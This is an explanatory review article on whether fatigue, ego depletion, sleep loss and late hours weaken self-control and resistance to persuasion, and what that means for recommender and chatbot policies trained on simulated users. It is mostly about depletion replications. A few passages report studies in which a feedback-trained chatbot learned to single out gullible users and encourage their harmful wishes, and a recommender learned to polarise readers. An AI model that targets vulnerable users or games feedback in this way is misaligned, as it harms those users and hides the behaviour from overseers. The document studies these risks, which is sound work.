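# Fatigue, late-night use and depleted self-control: do they make people easier to persuade or hook?

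## Why a user's state could matter to a system that learns from users

Many people believe they are easier to persuade, and worse at stopping what they are doing, when they are tired, distracted or up late. Psychologists have tested parts of this belief for decades, under several names and with mixed results. The question now also matters in practice because recommender systems (the software that picks the next video, post or product) and chatbots learn from users' responses, which come at all hours.

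A *window of susceptibility* is a period in which a person is easier to persuade, or less able to stop an activity, than at other times. For example, a woman might read an offer for a discounted yearly subscription at 10 a.m., after a normal night's sleep, and put her phone away. At 1 a.m. the next night, after eleven hours of work and ninety minutes of short videos, she sees the same offer. If her condition makes her more likely to accept it then, she is in a window of susceptibility. The same would apply if she were asked to believe a claim about a politician, or to keep chatting with a chatbot after typing good night.

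A *state*, such as tiredness, changes within one person over hours or days, while a *trait*, such as gullibility, is a stable difference between people. If late-night users buy more on average, each person's resistance may weaken after midnight, or impulsive buyers may be more likely to be awake then. Average sales figures fit both explanations, so to separate them, researchers have to measure the same people at different times or randomly assign people to be tired or rested.

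### What differs between 10 a.m. and 1 a.m.

Self-control and resistance to persuasion could both be weaker at the later hour. *Self-control* is acting on a goal one endorses despite an immediate impulse against it, such as keeping to her plan to be asleep by eleven. *A systematic review of ego depletion phenomenon in group-based hierarchical relations* treats it as part of self-regulation, which covers all management of thoughts, emotions and behaviour in line with one's goals. *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions* attributes the confusion in this field to the lack of a clear operational definition, meaning an agreed way to measure self-control in a laboratory. *Resistance to persuasion* is holding an attitude or refusing a request under pressure to change, for example by arguing back. Either capacity can fail without the other. She may see through the sales pitch and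 still fail to close the app, or she may believe something false but close the app promptly.

Several conditions could do the weakening, and everyday speech calls most of them "being tired".

| Condition | How a laboratory can produce it | What it would be in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ego depletion: a claimed drop in self-control after an earlier, unrelated act of self-control | A few minutes of a task that requires people to suppress a habit | She has just held back an angry reply to a colleague |
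| Mental fatigue: tiredness and unwillingness to exert effort after long cognitive work | An hour or more of a strenuous mental task | Eleven hours of work |
| Sleep loss: too little sleep, or too many hours awake | A night without sleep, or several short nights | She has been awake for eighteen hours |
| Cognitive load: a second demand on attention or working memory while a person judges or decides | Holding a long number in mind while answering | She reads the offer while following a video |
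| Time of day: the position of the body clock | The same test at different hours | It is 1 a.m. |

Ego depletion and mental fatigue are the two states that writers most often treat as one. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes how depletion experiments generally use two tasks in a row. The first demands self-control from only one group, and the second measures how much self-control each group has left. The first task is short. *The Strength Model of Self-Control in Sport and Exercise Psychology* describes one such study that used five minutes of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and a study of mental fatigue that kept participants at a demanding task for 90 minutes. Some studies find that people report more mental fatigue after a depletion task, and others find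 no difference. Five minutes of effort may therefore have little in common with a day of desk work.

Sleep loss may also differ from mental fatigue. In one model of sleep loss, the drive to fall asleep causes brief lapses, with normal performance in between. *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* tested for signs of such lapses in people who had done 60 to 90 minutes of strenuous mental work. Lapses should have made their choices fit the study's decision models less well and changed their response times, but neither happened. This was a single experiment, and it doesn't settle how sleep loss and mental fatigue are related.

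Part of the confusion comes from the word "fatigue". Researchers in several fields describe it as the using up of a limited resource, but *Bridging Exercise Science, Cognitive Psychology, and Medical Practice* points out that the resource is attention in vigilance research, metabolic fuel in exercise science, and time spent awake in sleep research. Scientific papers, like magazine articles, shift between these meanings. The introduction to *Self-Regulatory Capacities Are Depleted in a Domain-Specific Manner* starts with failures of willpower after a long workday, explains them by ego depletion, and then introduces "decision fatigue", the supposed result of making many choices.

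Each condition puts any window of susceptibility at a different time of day. Cognitive load can occur at 10 a.m. and ends when the competing task ends. Mental fatigue follows hours of work, so it may peak at six in the evening, or at dawn for a night nurse. The effects of sleep loss carry over into the next morning. Evidence about one condition is weak evidence about the others, and time of day alone would give a system a poor proxy for most of them.

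### How a policy learns from simulated users

A *policy* is the rule, usually learned, by which an AI system chooses what to show or say. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its policy to favour the actions that earned more. The reward can be a click, a rating, a thumbs-up or another minute in the app. Learning this way on live users is slow and can annoy them, so developers often use a *user simulator*, a program that stands in for human users during training or testing. In *Autonomous Information Seeking*, a survey of recommenders built on language models, Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026) list other uses, including stress tests for safety and fairness that existing logs of user behaviour cannot support.

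A user simulator typically generates feedback on each set of recommendations, computes the reward and determines when the user leaves, as KuaiSim does in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026). *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at ByteDance and two universities, shows how a policy can learn from such feedback. The researchers first trained a language model on the engagement histories of short-video users until it could predict how a given person would react to a new item, then froze it. The policy proposes a group of items for the same user history, the frozen model predicts a reaction to each, and a formula converts the reactions into rewards. Training then makes the policy more likely to recommend items that score above the group's average and less likely to recommend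 the rest. This comparison is hard to make with real people because showing someone one item changes the state in which they see the next.

A policy trained in simulation can be deployed to real users. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) at Pinterest built a simulator from an existing recommendation model, trained a policy on it to lengthen and enrich sessions, and deployed the policy on a video platform. In the live test, users watched 15.81% more videos for longer than ten seconds than they did under the older method. Chatbot developers are also moving toward training with simulated users. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write replies that a judge model cannot distinguish from a real user's, partly so that others can use it to train assistants.

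Suppose the policy now takes the time of day and session length as inputs and can choose when to make its offers. If users accept 10% of offers in the morning and 13% after midnight, late offers earn 30% more reward on average, and training makes them more frequent. The correlation between hour and reward is enough to cause this, even if no engineer writes a rule about tired people and the policy has no concept of tiredness.

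Some systems already choose when to send each user notifications, though their developers don't describe this as a way to catch people when they are weak. *TIM* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the Chinese video app Kuaishou that divides the day into equal slots, estimates how likely each user is to click on a notification in each slot, and spreads the day's notifications in proportion. Compared with even spacing, this raised the click rate by 1.2% and daily active users by 0.1%, while the gain in watch time was too small to distinguish from chance. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026), which gives advice on writing notifications with language models, also treats send time as a core part of the system, since a dinner offer sent at 6 a.m. is wasted.

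The notification system of Douyin, another Chinese video app, takes the current time and the time of the last notification as inputs, and decides whether to send one now and how long to wait before deciding again. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who describe it in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, found a strong evening pattern. For habitually active users who had not yet opened the app that day, the system became more likely to send a notification as the day went on, with a peak in the evening. For people who seldom use the app, it became less likely to send one. The developers reason that a heavy user still absent at night is worth reminding, while a light user still absent will probably not come. Their explanation does not involve fatigue. The policy also learned from six months of logs, not from simulated users, so the result shows that a policy can learn when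 to send notifications, but not that it has found a time when users are more susceptible.

Designers of health apps pursue the same idea for the user's benefit. They call it *receptivity*, which *Graphing the Everyday* (2026) defines as a user's momentary willingness and ability to engage with an intervention, such as a prompt to take a walk. Their simulators routinely include user states. *StepCountJITAI* (2024), a simulator for exercise prompts, assumes that each person varies over time and that people differ from one another. In a simulation for *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026), the effect of a prompt depends on a vulnerability score that climbs steeply as the simulated person's mood worsens, and a prompt sent while the person is doing well is a burden. A policy can learn good timing in this simulation because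 the person has better and worse moments. Receptivity is harder to judge in real people. *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (2025) gives the example of a student who accepts a breathing exercise during one stressful exam and ignores it during another.

Research on manipulation has mostly left out users' temporary states, such as fatigue. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users. Some of these users, called "gameable", rewarded harmful encouragement and had background descriptions that hinted they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while it behaved properly with everyone else. But the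 researchers had set gullibility as a trait, so the experiment could not show whether a chatbot would learn to target users at the times when they are more vulnerable.

The same limitation applies to any simulator whose users don't change. If a simulated user is equally likely to accept an offer at any hour and after any length of session, offers at 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. earn the same average reward, so training gives the policy no reason to prefer either time. A long session may still hint at a user's stable traits, but a policy can learn to time offers to changes within one person only if the simulated person changes. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) shows how readily a policy can exploit users who do change. Its simulated news readers had political preferences that recommendations could shift, and the recommender learned to profile the readers, polarise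 them, and then serve the preferences it had created.

A few recommender simulators include a fatigue variable, such as those in *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) and *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), while the simulated shoppers in *Time-Constrained Recommendations* (2025) have a time budget that does not depend on their satisfaction. Adding such variables carries a risk because, as Lin and colleagues warn, a policy may overfit to the quirks of its simulator. If simulated users become easier to influence after midnight and real users do not, the policy will learn to exploit a *simulator artifact*, a feature that real people lack, and a safety test will show a danger that real users do not face.

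### How to read the evidence

How much this matters depends on whether people really change in this way, and by how much. Most experiments compare two groups, say one rested and one tired, and report an effect size called *d*, which is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation within groups. An effect size is easier to picture as the chance that a random person from the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random person from the other group. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 50% when there is no effect, about 52% at d = 0.06, and about 58% at d = 0.3. For comparison, a random man is taller than a random woman about 92% of the time, which corresponds to a d of roughly 2.

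An effect too small to notice in one person can still benefit a system that makes millions of requests. Suppose that 10% of rested people accept an offer. If fatigue increased everyone's readiness to accept by d = 0.06, about 11% would accept, and an increase of d = 0.3 would bring that to about 16%. Small effects also require large experiments to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting d = 0.3 at the usual significance level, an experiment needs about 175 people in each group, and for d = 0.06 it needs about 4,400.

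Much of the older research used far smaller samples, which makes *publication bias* a serious problem. Journals accept positive results more readily than null results, and researchers often don't write up the null ones. With 30 people per group, a result is significant only if the observed d is above roughly 0.5, so small published studies can show a sizeable average effect even when the true effect is tiny or zero.

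*Preregistration* is a partial remedy. Researchers file their hypothesis, sample size and analysis before they collect the data, so they cannot try several analyses and report the one that worked. In a preregistered multi-lab study, many laboratories follow the same plan, which also provides enough participants to detect a small effect. Several such studies have tested ego depletion, but it is still disputed.

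The first question is whether the same person becomes easier to persuade, or less able to stop, after exerting self-control, after hours of mental work, while distracted, after poor sleep or late at night, and by how much. The second is whether the simulated users on which developers train and test AI systems should have any such periods of vulnerability. Leaving out a real one hides a way to manipulate people, while including a false one teaches the system something untrue about them.

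## Does using self-control weaken it? The ego-depletion experiments and their replications

Ego depletion is the hypothesis that one act of self-control weakens the next, unrelated one. If this is right, someone who has just held back an angry reply to a colleague should find it harder to close an app a few minutes later. People restrain themselves many times a day, so these periods of susceptibility would be short but very frequent. *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) counts over 1,000 independent studies of the hypothesis, and psychologists still disagree about what the results mean.

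### The radish experiment

Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (1998), in *Ego Depletion*, introduced the idea that using self-control weakens it, with an experiment on hungry students. They told the students that the study was about taste. Two groups sat at a table with fresh chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes. One could eat the cookies, and the other had to eat radishes and leave the cookies alone. A third group saw no food. All the students were then given a seemingly unrelated task, tracing geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice. The figures were unsolvable, and the researchers measured how long each student kept trying. The radish group gave up after about 8 minutes on average, the cookie group after about 19, and the group without food after about 21.

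Random assignment in this two-task design keeps traits such as impulsiveness from explaining the result. The comparison group does a version of the first task that needs little self-control, which rules out the mere effect of taking part. The second task has to differ from the first, because people who resist sweets and then give in to sweets may just want them more. If they also give up sooner on a puzzle, something more general seems to have changed. Most later experiments add a *manipulation check*, a few questions about how difficult, effortful, tiring or frustrating the first task was.

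In experiments with several pairs of tasks, Baumeister and colleagues found that people did worse on the second task after exercising self-control or making a choice in the first. Students who suppressed their emotions then did worse at anagrams, and students who made a meaningful personal choice gave up sooner on puzzles. If self-control were a mental routine that takes a while to get going, the first task would have improved performance on the second. Because these activities have little in common, the researchers proposed that self-control and choice both draw on one inner resource.

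### From running out of fuel to saving it

In the original theory, each act of self-control uses up some willpower, and when little remains, the next act is more likely to fail. The name "ego depletion" pays homage to Freud, who also thought of the self as partly made of energy (Baumeister and Vohs, 2016).

In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister describes an early problem with the fuel theory. Depleted participants performed well when experimenters offered them a good incentive, though they were even more depleted afterwards. They could not have done this if they had run out of fuel, so he revised the theory to say that people conserve energy long before they run out. He compares this to tired muscles, which can still produce full force if someone offers the person money. In Baumeister and Vohs's version, the brain monitors how fast it is using energy and cuts back when the rate is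 unsustainable. It releases more when demands are exceptionally high, when the task matters to the person, or when rest or food is near.

With this revision, the theory predicts that a depleted person who cares about the outcome can resist persuasion as well as a rested one, so any weakness should appear mainly where little seems to be at stake, as with a cheap subscription. The revision also makes the theory harder to refute. If depleted participants do as well as the control group, a defender can reply that they were motivated enough to draw on their reserves.

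Inzlicht and Schmeichel propose that effort is unpleasant, so people who have exerted themselves become less willing to do so again and more drawn to rewards, without any resource running out. The two-task design cannot distinguish this from the resource theory, because people stop early whether they are unable or unwilling to continue.

### The 2010 meta-analysis and publication bias

For about a decade the published evidence looked strong. In 2010 Hagger and three colleagues combined 198 tests from 83 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.62. With an effect that large, a randomly chosen person from the control group outperforms a randomly chosen depleted person about 67% of the time.

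Carter and McCullough then re-analysed the same studies with a correction for publication bias. Such corrections compare each study's effect with its standard error, a measure of imprecision that shrinks as samples grow. If small studies report much larger effects than big ones, small studies with weak results probably went unpublished. The analyst extends the trend to an imaginary study with a standard error of zero and takes the effect at that point as the corrected one. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, the corrected effect was not meaningfully different from zero. In 2015 Carter, McCullough and two colleagues collected a new set of studies, using stricter inclusion rules and including unpublished results, and sorted them by the type of second task. They found a reliable effect only on standardized test scores.

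The correction can also remove too much. Small studies may have larger true effects for reasons other than bias. For example, a team with few participants can run a longer and more demanding first task. Junhua Dang, who later led two of the multi-lab studies, reported a medium effect even after correcting for bias, once he had excluded studies with ineffective first tasks. That result depends on how effectiveness was judged. If a first task counts as ineffective because people did well afterwards, excluding it is bound to raise the average effect.

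*Is Ego-Depletion Resistant to Replication Failures?*, a Replication Index blog post, analyzes 1,818 statistical tests from 166 articles. Of these tests, 69% were significant, a striking number of them only barely. The post estimates from the distribution of significant results that only 13% of tests would have been significant if researchers had reported them all. Some of the tests were manipulation checks or other comparisons rather than tests of depletion. The estimated share of significant results that are false is also very uncertain, ranging from 18% to 84%. But the surplus of results just past the significance threshold is what one would expect if researchers and journals had filtered out nonsignificant results.

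Baumeister objects that chance would also have produced hundreds of significant results in which people performed better when depleted, and there are almost none. He is right that chance alone is a poor explanation. If the true effect were zero, only one study in forty would find a significant result in the predicted direction, so hundreds of successes would require many thousands of hidden failures. But researchers who can choose among several outcomes and rules for excluding participants will reach significance much more often than one time in forty, and they tend to make choices that favor their theory. A very small true effect would make results in the predicted direction more common still.

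Direct attempts to reproduce the effect also failed. In *Failure to Replicate Depletion of Self-Control*, Xu, Demos and colleagues (2014) ran four studies in which people took a self-control test, crossed out letters under rules that did or did not demand self-control, and then took the test again. The tests measured how long people could squeeze a handgrip and how well they did on a version of the Stroop task. This design measures the change in each person, so it fits the idea of a window of susceptibility better than most do. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* also found no ego depletion in the data of Many Labs 3, a large collaborative replication project.

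### Four multi-lab studies

Preregistered multi-lab studies avoid much of this bias. Hagger and Chatzisarantis led the first, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016). Two more appeared in 2021: *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, by Dang, Barker and colleagues, and *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, by Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues. In 2025 Dang, Xiao and colleagues published a study with a much longer first task.

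| Study | First task and its length | Second task | Size | Effect d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, 2016 | Spotting the letter "e" under a simple or complicated rule; about as long as in many earlier studies | Picking out the odd digit in a row of three | 23 laboratories, 2,141 people | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 256 Stroop trials; about 7 minutes if each answer takes a second | Identifying a letter on the side opposite a flash | 12 laboratories, 1,775 people | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19); 0.16 (0.05 to 0.26) for reaction time after exclusions |
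| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | Crossing out letters for 7 and then 8 minutes, or writing a story without two common letters for 5 minutes | Unsolvable figures, or estimation questions | 36 laboratories, 3,531 people | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | Looking away from flashes for 30 to 40 minutes | Responding to some signals and holding back on others | 14 samples, 2,078 people | 0.31 to 0.35 |

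In the 2016 replication, participants watched words appear on a screen. The control group pressed a button whenever a word contained an "e", while the depletion group had to hold back if the "e" was near another vowel. Both groups then picked out the odd digit in rows such as 121 and 112 (Medical Xpress, 2016). In 121, the odd digit is the 2 in second place, so its value matches its position. In 112, the 2 is in third place, so people have to ignore its position to answer correctly. The depletion group did no worse at this task than the control group.

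*Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016) reports that all but one of the laboratories had predicted a real effect. According to Discover Magazine, two laboratories found a significant effect, one found a significant effect in the reverse direction, and the other 20 found no clear effect. The effect was slightly larger among English speakers (d = 0.14) but still not significant, and Hagger and Chatzisarantis found no reliable difference between the language groups.

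For the 2021 study, Dang and colleagues chose two tasks that had produced an effect of about 0.48 in an earlier preregistered experiment. The depletion group did a Stroop task in which three-quarters of the words clashed with their ink colour, while the control group did a version in which word and ink always matched. The second task was the *antisaccade task*, in which a symbol flashes on one side of the screen and a letter then appears on the other side for a tenth of a second. Anyone who reflexively looks at the flash will probably miss the letter.

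Across the 12 laboratories, the effect on errors, the preregistered main outcome, was d = 0.10, about a fifth of the earlier effect. Only one laboratory found a significant difference on its own. The 0.10 figure is a better summary than 0.16, which applies only to reaction times after the researchers excluded people who might have answered at random. They had not preregistered this exclusion, and it left the effect on errors at 0.10.

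Supporters of the theory led the other 2021 study, which makes its result harder to dismiss. Kathleen Vohs had developed the theory with Baumeister for years. She and Brandon Schmeichel asked experts on depletion to propose tasks, had the participating laboratories rate them, and let each laboratory use one of two pairs of tasks. In 20 laboratories, participants first crossed out every "e" on a page until this became a habit. The depletion group then switched to a complicated rule, and afterward everyone traced figures, some of them unsolvable. In the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote a story about a trip, and the depletion group had to avoid words with the letters A and N. Everyone then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

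To keep the lead researchers' hopes from influencing the analysis, statisticians ran the planned tests before the researchers received the data. The overall effect of d = 0.06 was not significant. The statisticians also found that the data were about 4.4 times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was around 0.30. This is evidence against an effect of around 0.30, but not against one as small as 0.05.

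Two details in the results favour the theory. The researchers had to exclude 30% of participants under rules fixed in advance, far more than they expected. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant (d = 0.08), though this analysis was exploratory. The depletion group also gave up sooner on the figure-tracing task, by 27 seconds out of about 17 minutes. In the 1998 experiment, which used a similar puzzle and about twenty students per group, the radish group gave up more than ten minutes sooner than the chocolate group.

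The results of the three studies with short first tasks are more alike than the debate about them suggests. Weighting each study by its precision gives a combined effect of about d = 0.07 (95% interval roughly 0.02 to 0.12), though this figure is rough because the tasks differ. An experiment needs thousands of people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably, and almost none of the older studies had anywhere near that many.

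Dang and colleagues argued in 2025 that the first tasks in earlier studies had been too weak. Their participants, some in laboratories and others online, did a demanding antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes, then a *Go/No-go task*, in which people respond quickly to one kind of signal and hold back on another. The effect was between 0.31 and 0.35, and it did not vary measurably more between samples than chance would produce. The data were over 700 times more likely if there was an effect than if there was none.

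The length of the first task is the obvious explanation for why the 2025 study's result differs from those of earlier studies, and Hagger's 2010 meta-analysis also found larger effects after longer tasks. But the 2025 study also used different tasks. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to randomly assign people to, say, 7 or 35 minutes of the same task and then give everyone the same test. The 2025 study's two tasks both require people to watch a screen and suppress a quick, automatic response, so they are more alike than resisting chocolate and working on puzzles, the tasks in the original radish experiment. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the original claim that using self-control in one area of life weakens it in a very different one.

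### Were the participants in the failed studies depleted?

Baumeister considers the matter settled. He argues that most researchers who found no effect had never produced the depleted state, so they had not tested the theory. He compares a short first task to waking up ten minutes early, which has less effect than losing four hours of sleep.

Baumeister and Vohs complained that participants in the 2016 replication never built up a habit of responding to every "e", so they had nothing to override. Hagger and Chatzisarantis replied that under time pressure people do feel an urge to respond to any "e" and have to restrain it. In a commentary with the same title as the replication, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Dang (2016) pooled data from 2,058 participants and looked at the manipulation checks. The depletion group rated its task as more effortful, difficult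 and frustrating than the control group did, but the groups barely differed in tiredness (d = 0.07). Even in the depletion group, effort was the only rating above the middle of the scale.

Dang also found that in the depletion group, people who reported more effort on the first task did worse on the second. The control group showed no such link. Ratings of difficulty, fatigue and frustration did not show this pattern. Baumeister takes the effort result to mean that the effect appeared in the people who were actually depleted. But differences in ability could produce the same result, because people were not randomly assigned to make more or less effort. Someone who is poor at this kind of task will find the complicated version hard work and will also be slow on the digit task, depleted or not. The simple version is easy for everybody, so effort on it would reveal little about ability.

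The objection is much weaker for the study by Vohs and colleagues. Their letter task included the habit that critics said was missing in 2016, and before collecting data they chose ratings of effort and difficulty as the main check on whether the first task worked. Both tasks passed easily, with the groups' ratings differing by d = 0.46 for the letter task and a very large d = 3.09 for the writing task. The depletion group also reported more fatigue, though only by about d = 0.24. If effortful self-control produces a depleted state, the writing task should have produced it, yet the effect on the estimation questions was d = 0.01.

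Englert and Bertrams blame the estimation questions for this. Clinicians designed them to identify patients with conditions such as dementia, and participants earn points for typical answers to questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has, whether or not those answers are accurate. The questions may have little to do with self-control. This criticism is reasonable, but it concerns the second task, so it does not support the claim that people were not depleted. Englert and Bertrams also suspect that the control group in the letter task had to fight boredom, which takes self-control too and would have made the groups more alike. And they doubt that persisting at an unsolvable puzzle shows good self-control, since stopping is best once a person sees that it cannot be solved. This last objection applies equally to the radish experiment.

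Fatigue may be a better sign of the depleted state than effort. In an exploratory analysis, Vohs and colleagues found that the depletion effect was larger among people who said the first task had tired them. But participants gave these ratings after the second task, so poor performance on it may have raised their fatigue ratings. Someone who had just given up on a puzzle might well remember the whole session as tiring. Dang and colleagues' 2021 study avoided this problem by collecting ratings between the two tasks.

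Researchers can therefore check whether people were depleted without looking at their later performance, but only if they agree on the check beforehand, which they have not done. Effort ratings show that a task was hard, but not that it left people in an altered state. Many experiments still rely on such ratings. *Oculomotor response inhibition and distractor suppression following prior self-control exertion in athletes*, for example, confirms its Stroop manipulation only with ratings of difficulty and effort. Hagger and Chatzisarantis doubt that feelings of fatigue fully capture depletion, and Dang has similar doubts about all four ratings. If no rating counts, the only remaining sign of depletion is worse performance on the second task. No result could then count against the theory, because every null result would be taken to show that the participants were not depleted.

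Some of Baumeister's other arguments conflict with the record. He writes that replications tend to fail when a computer administers them and succeed when people interact in person. But the 2025 study he celebrates used computer tasks and tested some participants online, while Vohs and colleagues had experimenters hand out sheets of paper. He also says that an editor had one multi-lab team bury its significant result in a supplementary file. His description fits the study by Vohs and colleagues, but its abstract reports the significant result of d = 0.08. He describes the effect in the 2025 study as medium or large, but it lies between small and medium by the usual convention, in which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

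### Is the 2025 effect ordinary fatigue?

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who proposed the rival theory of ego depletion and whose laboratory took part in the study by Vohs and colleagues, accepts the 2025 result. He calls it about as convincing as results in psychology get, and he discloses that he has worked with Dang. But in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he argues that half an hour of intense mental work produces ordinary fatigue, which researchers have studied for over a century. The original theory made the bolder claim that a few minutes of resisting a cookie could exhaust something specific to self-control. In his view, the new study does not make the experiments that relied on such brief tasks any more credible.

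His reasoning about the brief tasks holds, because an effect after 35 minutes is not evidence of an effect after five. Researchers have linked brief depletion to impulse buying, prejudice, poor decisions and much else, and each of these findings would need a new test with a first task that does deplete self-control. Inzlicht estimates that such a test would take about 320 participants. Researchers still use short tasks. In *Ego depletion and its role regarding the attitudes and behavior*, a study of sustainable food choices, participants spent six minutes copying a text while leaving out the letters "e" and "n".

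Inzlicht goes too far when he calls most of the older studies dead and writes that two massive replications found nothing. He leaves out the third large study with a short first task, Dang and colleagues' 2021 study, which found a small but significant effect. Together, the three studies are compatible with a true effect of around 0.07. An effect that small may exist, but it could have produced the large differences in the older experiments only with the help of chance and selective reporting.

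His claim that the 2025 effect is just fatigue is harder to test, partly because the two sides now use similar words. Baumeister calls ego depletion a kind of fatigue, and Hagger and Chatzisarantis wrote in 2016 that they believed in a real phenomenon analogous to cognitive fatigue. Ego depletion still differs from fatigue in general because self-control, and not just any hard work, is supposed to cause the decline. An experiment could test this by having one group suppress reflexes for 35 minutes while another group does equally tiring work that requires little suppression, such as mental arithmetic. If both groups then did equally badly on a test of self-control, there would be no need to assume a special resource. If the first group did worse, the original theory would regain some support.

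The time scale doesn't fit Inzlicht's account perfectly either. He writes that the effects of fatigue usually emerge after hours of effort, and both he and Baumeister point to doctors and nurses who become less careful over a long shift. The thirty to forty minutes in the 2025 study is much shorter than a shift, though much longer than the usual depletion task. The result could mean that fatigue sets in faster when the work is intense enough. The study doesn't show whether people had become unable to control themselves or merely unwilling to make the effort, and both theories can explain the result.

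### From button presses to temptation

How long the woman with the subscription offer has been exerting self-control matters more than what her state is called. Holding back one angry reply is like the short tasks, after which people perform almost normally. Half an hour of work that requires constant restraint is closer to the 2025 study, where the evidence for a decline in self-control is much better.

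Even that evidence comes from a button-pressing task, in which participants in the 2025 study had to hold back a response they had no reason to care about. They did not read a persuasive message, receive an offer, or face anything they wanted but had decided to avoid. The effect on such choices could be larger or smaller. If tired people are more strongly drawn to rewards, as Inzlicht and Schmeichel propose, a tempting video could be harder to resist than the urge to press a button. But if people save their energy for what matters, as Baumeister and Vohs believe, they might make mistakes on a dull computer task and still turn down an expensive purchase.

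## Mental fatigue after hours of work, and the search for it in real decisions

The woman who sees the subscription offer at 1 a.m. has worked for eleven hours, far longer than the first task in any multi-lab study of ego depletion. To study the effects of this kind of mental fatigue, researchers have kept volunteers at demanding tasks for most of a day and searched the records of judges, doctors and nurses for decisions that change as the hours pass. These records cover millions of decisions, but in most sets of records, fatigue is hard to separate from everything else that changes during a working day.

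### Why tired people might avoid effort

According to the main rival of the resource theory, tired people are less willing, but no less able, to make an effort because it has become more burdensome. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind this account in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. Hard decisions take mental effort because a person has to gather information, weigh options and imagine outcomes. Prolonged effort feels unpleasant, perhaps because attention given to one task is unavailable for others. People then weigh this unpleasantness against the expected benefits and make an effort only where they think it will be worthwhile.

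The best argument for this view is that incentives improve performance even in exhausted people. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, accept that argument but think the view is incomplete. They argue that if fatigue only served to move people on to more rewarding activities, the brain could do this without making anyone feel tired. In burnout and depression, fatigue even keeps people from things they would enjoy. The researchers therefore look for a physical reason why cognitive control takes more effort when people are tired.

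Willingness to make an effort can also change quickly. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021) modelled how people weigh effort against reward and inferred two forms of fatigue that rise and fall on different time scales. Both made people less willing to work for a reward.

### A formula for tired choices

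Economists have a formal version of the effort-cost account, the theory of *rational inattention*. Information improves decisions but takes effort to acquire, so a person has to choose how closely to look before deciding. In the theory's standard form, the chance of choosing an option follows a simple rule:

P(option) ∝ prior weight × exp(payoff/λ)

The prior weight reflects how often the person picks that option in general. The payoff is what the option is worth in this case, and λ is the cost of information. Dividing each option's term by the sum of all the terms gives the probability that the person picks it. Andersson and colleagues treat fatigue as an increase in λ.

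Suppose a person puts a weight of 0.7 on her default and 0.3 on an alternative, and for simplicity these weights stay fixed. The better option has a payoff of 1 and the other 0. If the alternative is better and λ is 0.5, its term is 0.3 × e², or about 2.22, and the default's is 0.7, so she chooses the alternative 2.22/2.92 = 76% of the time.

| Cost of information λ | Chooses the alternative when it is better | Chooses the default when it is better |
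|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 54% | 86% |
| 2 | 41% | 79% |

As λ rises, her choices depend less on which option is better and drift back toward 30% and 70%, the weights she started with. Most of the damage occurs when she should have departed from her default. In the full theory the weights change too, because someone who finds it harder to examine the options will examine them less and settle for what is usually right. If the default is better in 70% of cases, she then chooses it 76% of the time at λ = 0.5, 93% at λ = 1, and always at λ = 2, when she no longer examines the options at all.

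Fatigue should therefore push people toward their defaults, whether that means accepting or refusing. If the woman normally dismisses offers, she will miss more of the good ones when she is tired. If she normally taps "accept" to clear a prompt off her screen, her chance of accepting a bad offer rises from 24% at λ = 0.5 to 59% at λ = 2. Sometimes the seller sets the default. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) describes a study of German car buyers who accepted the manufacturer's preset option more often later in a long series of choices, particularly after choosing among many alternatives.

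The rule depends only on the ratio of payoff to λ, so higher stakes can offset the effect of fatigue. With a payoff of 10 instead of 1, raising λ from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of choosing the better alternative only from almost 100% to 98%. Baumeister and Vohs's revised resource theory also predicts that fatigue matters less when the stakes are high, so evidence that it does would not favour either theory.

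### A day of hard work in the laboratory

If fatigue makes effort more off-putting, tired people should turn down rewards that require it. *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* notes that researchers had found this after sleep loss and physical exertion but had not yet tested it after mental work. Wiehler and colleagues tested it by having 40 people do letter tasks for six and a quarter hours.

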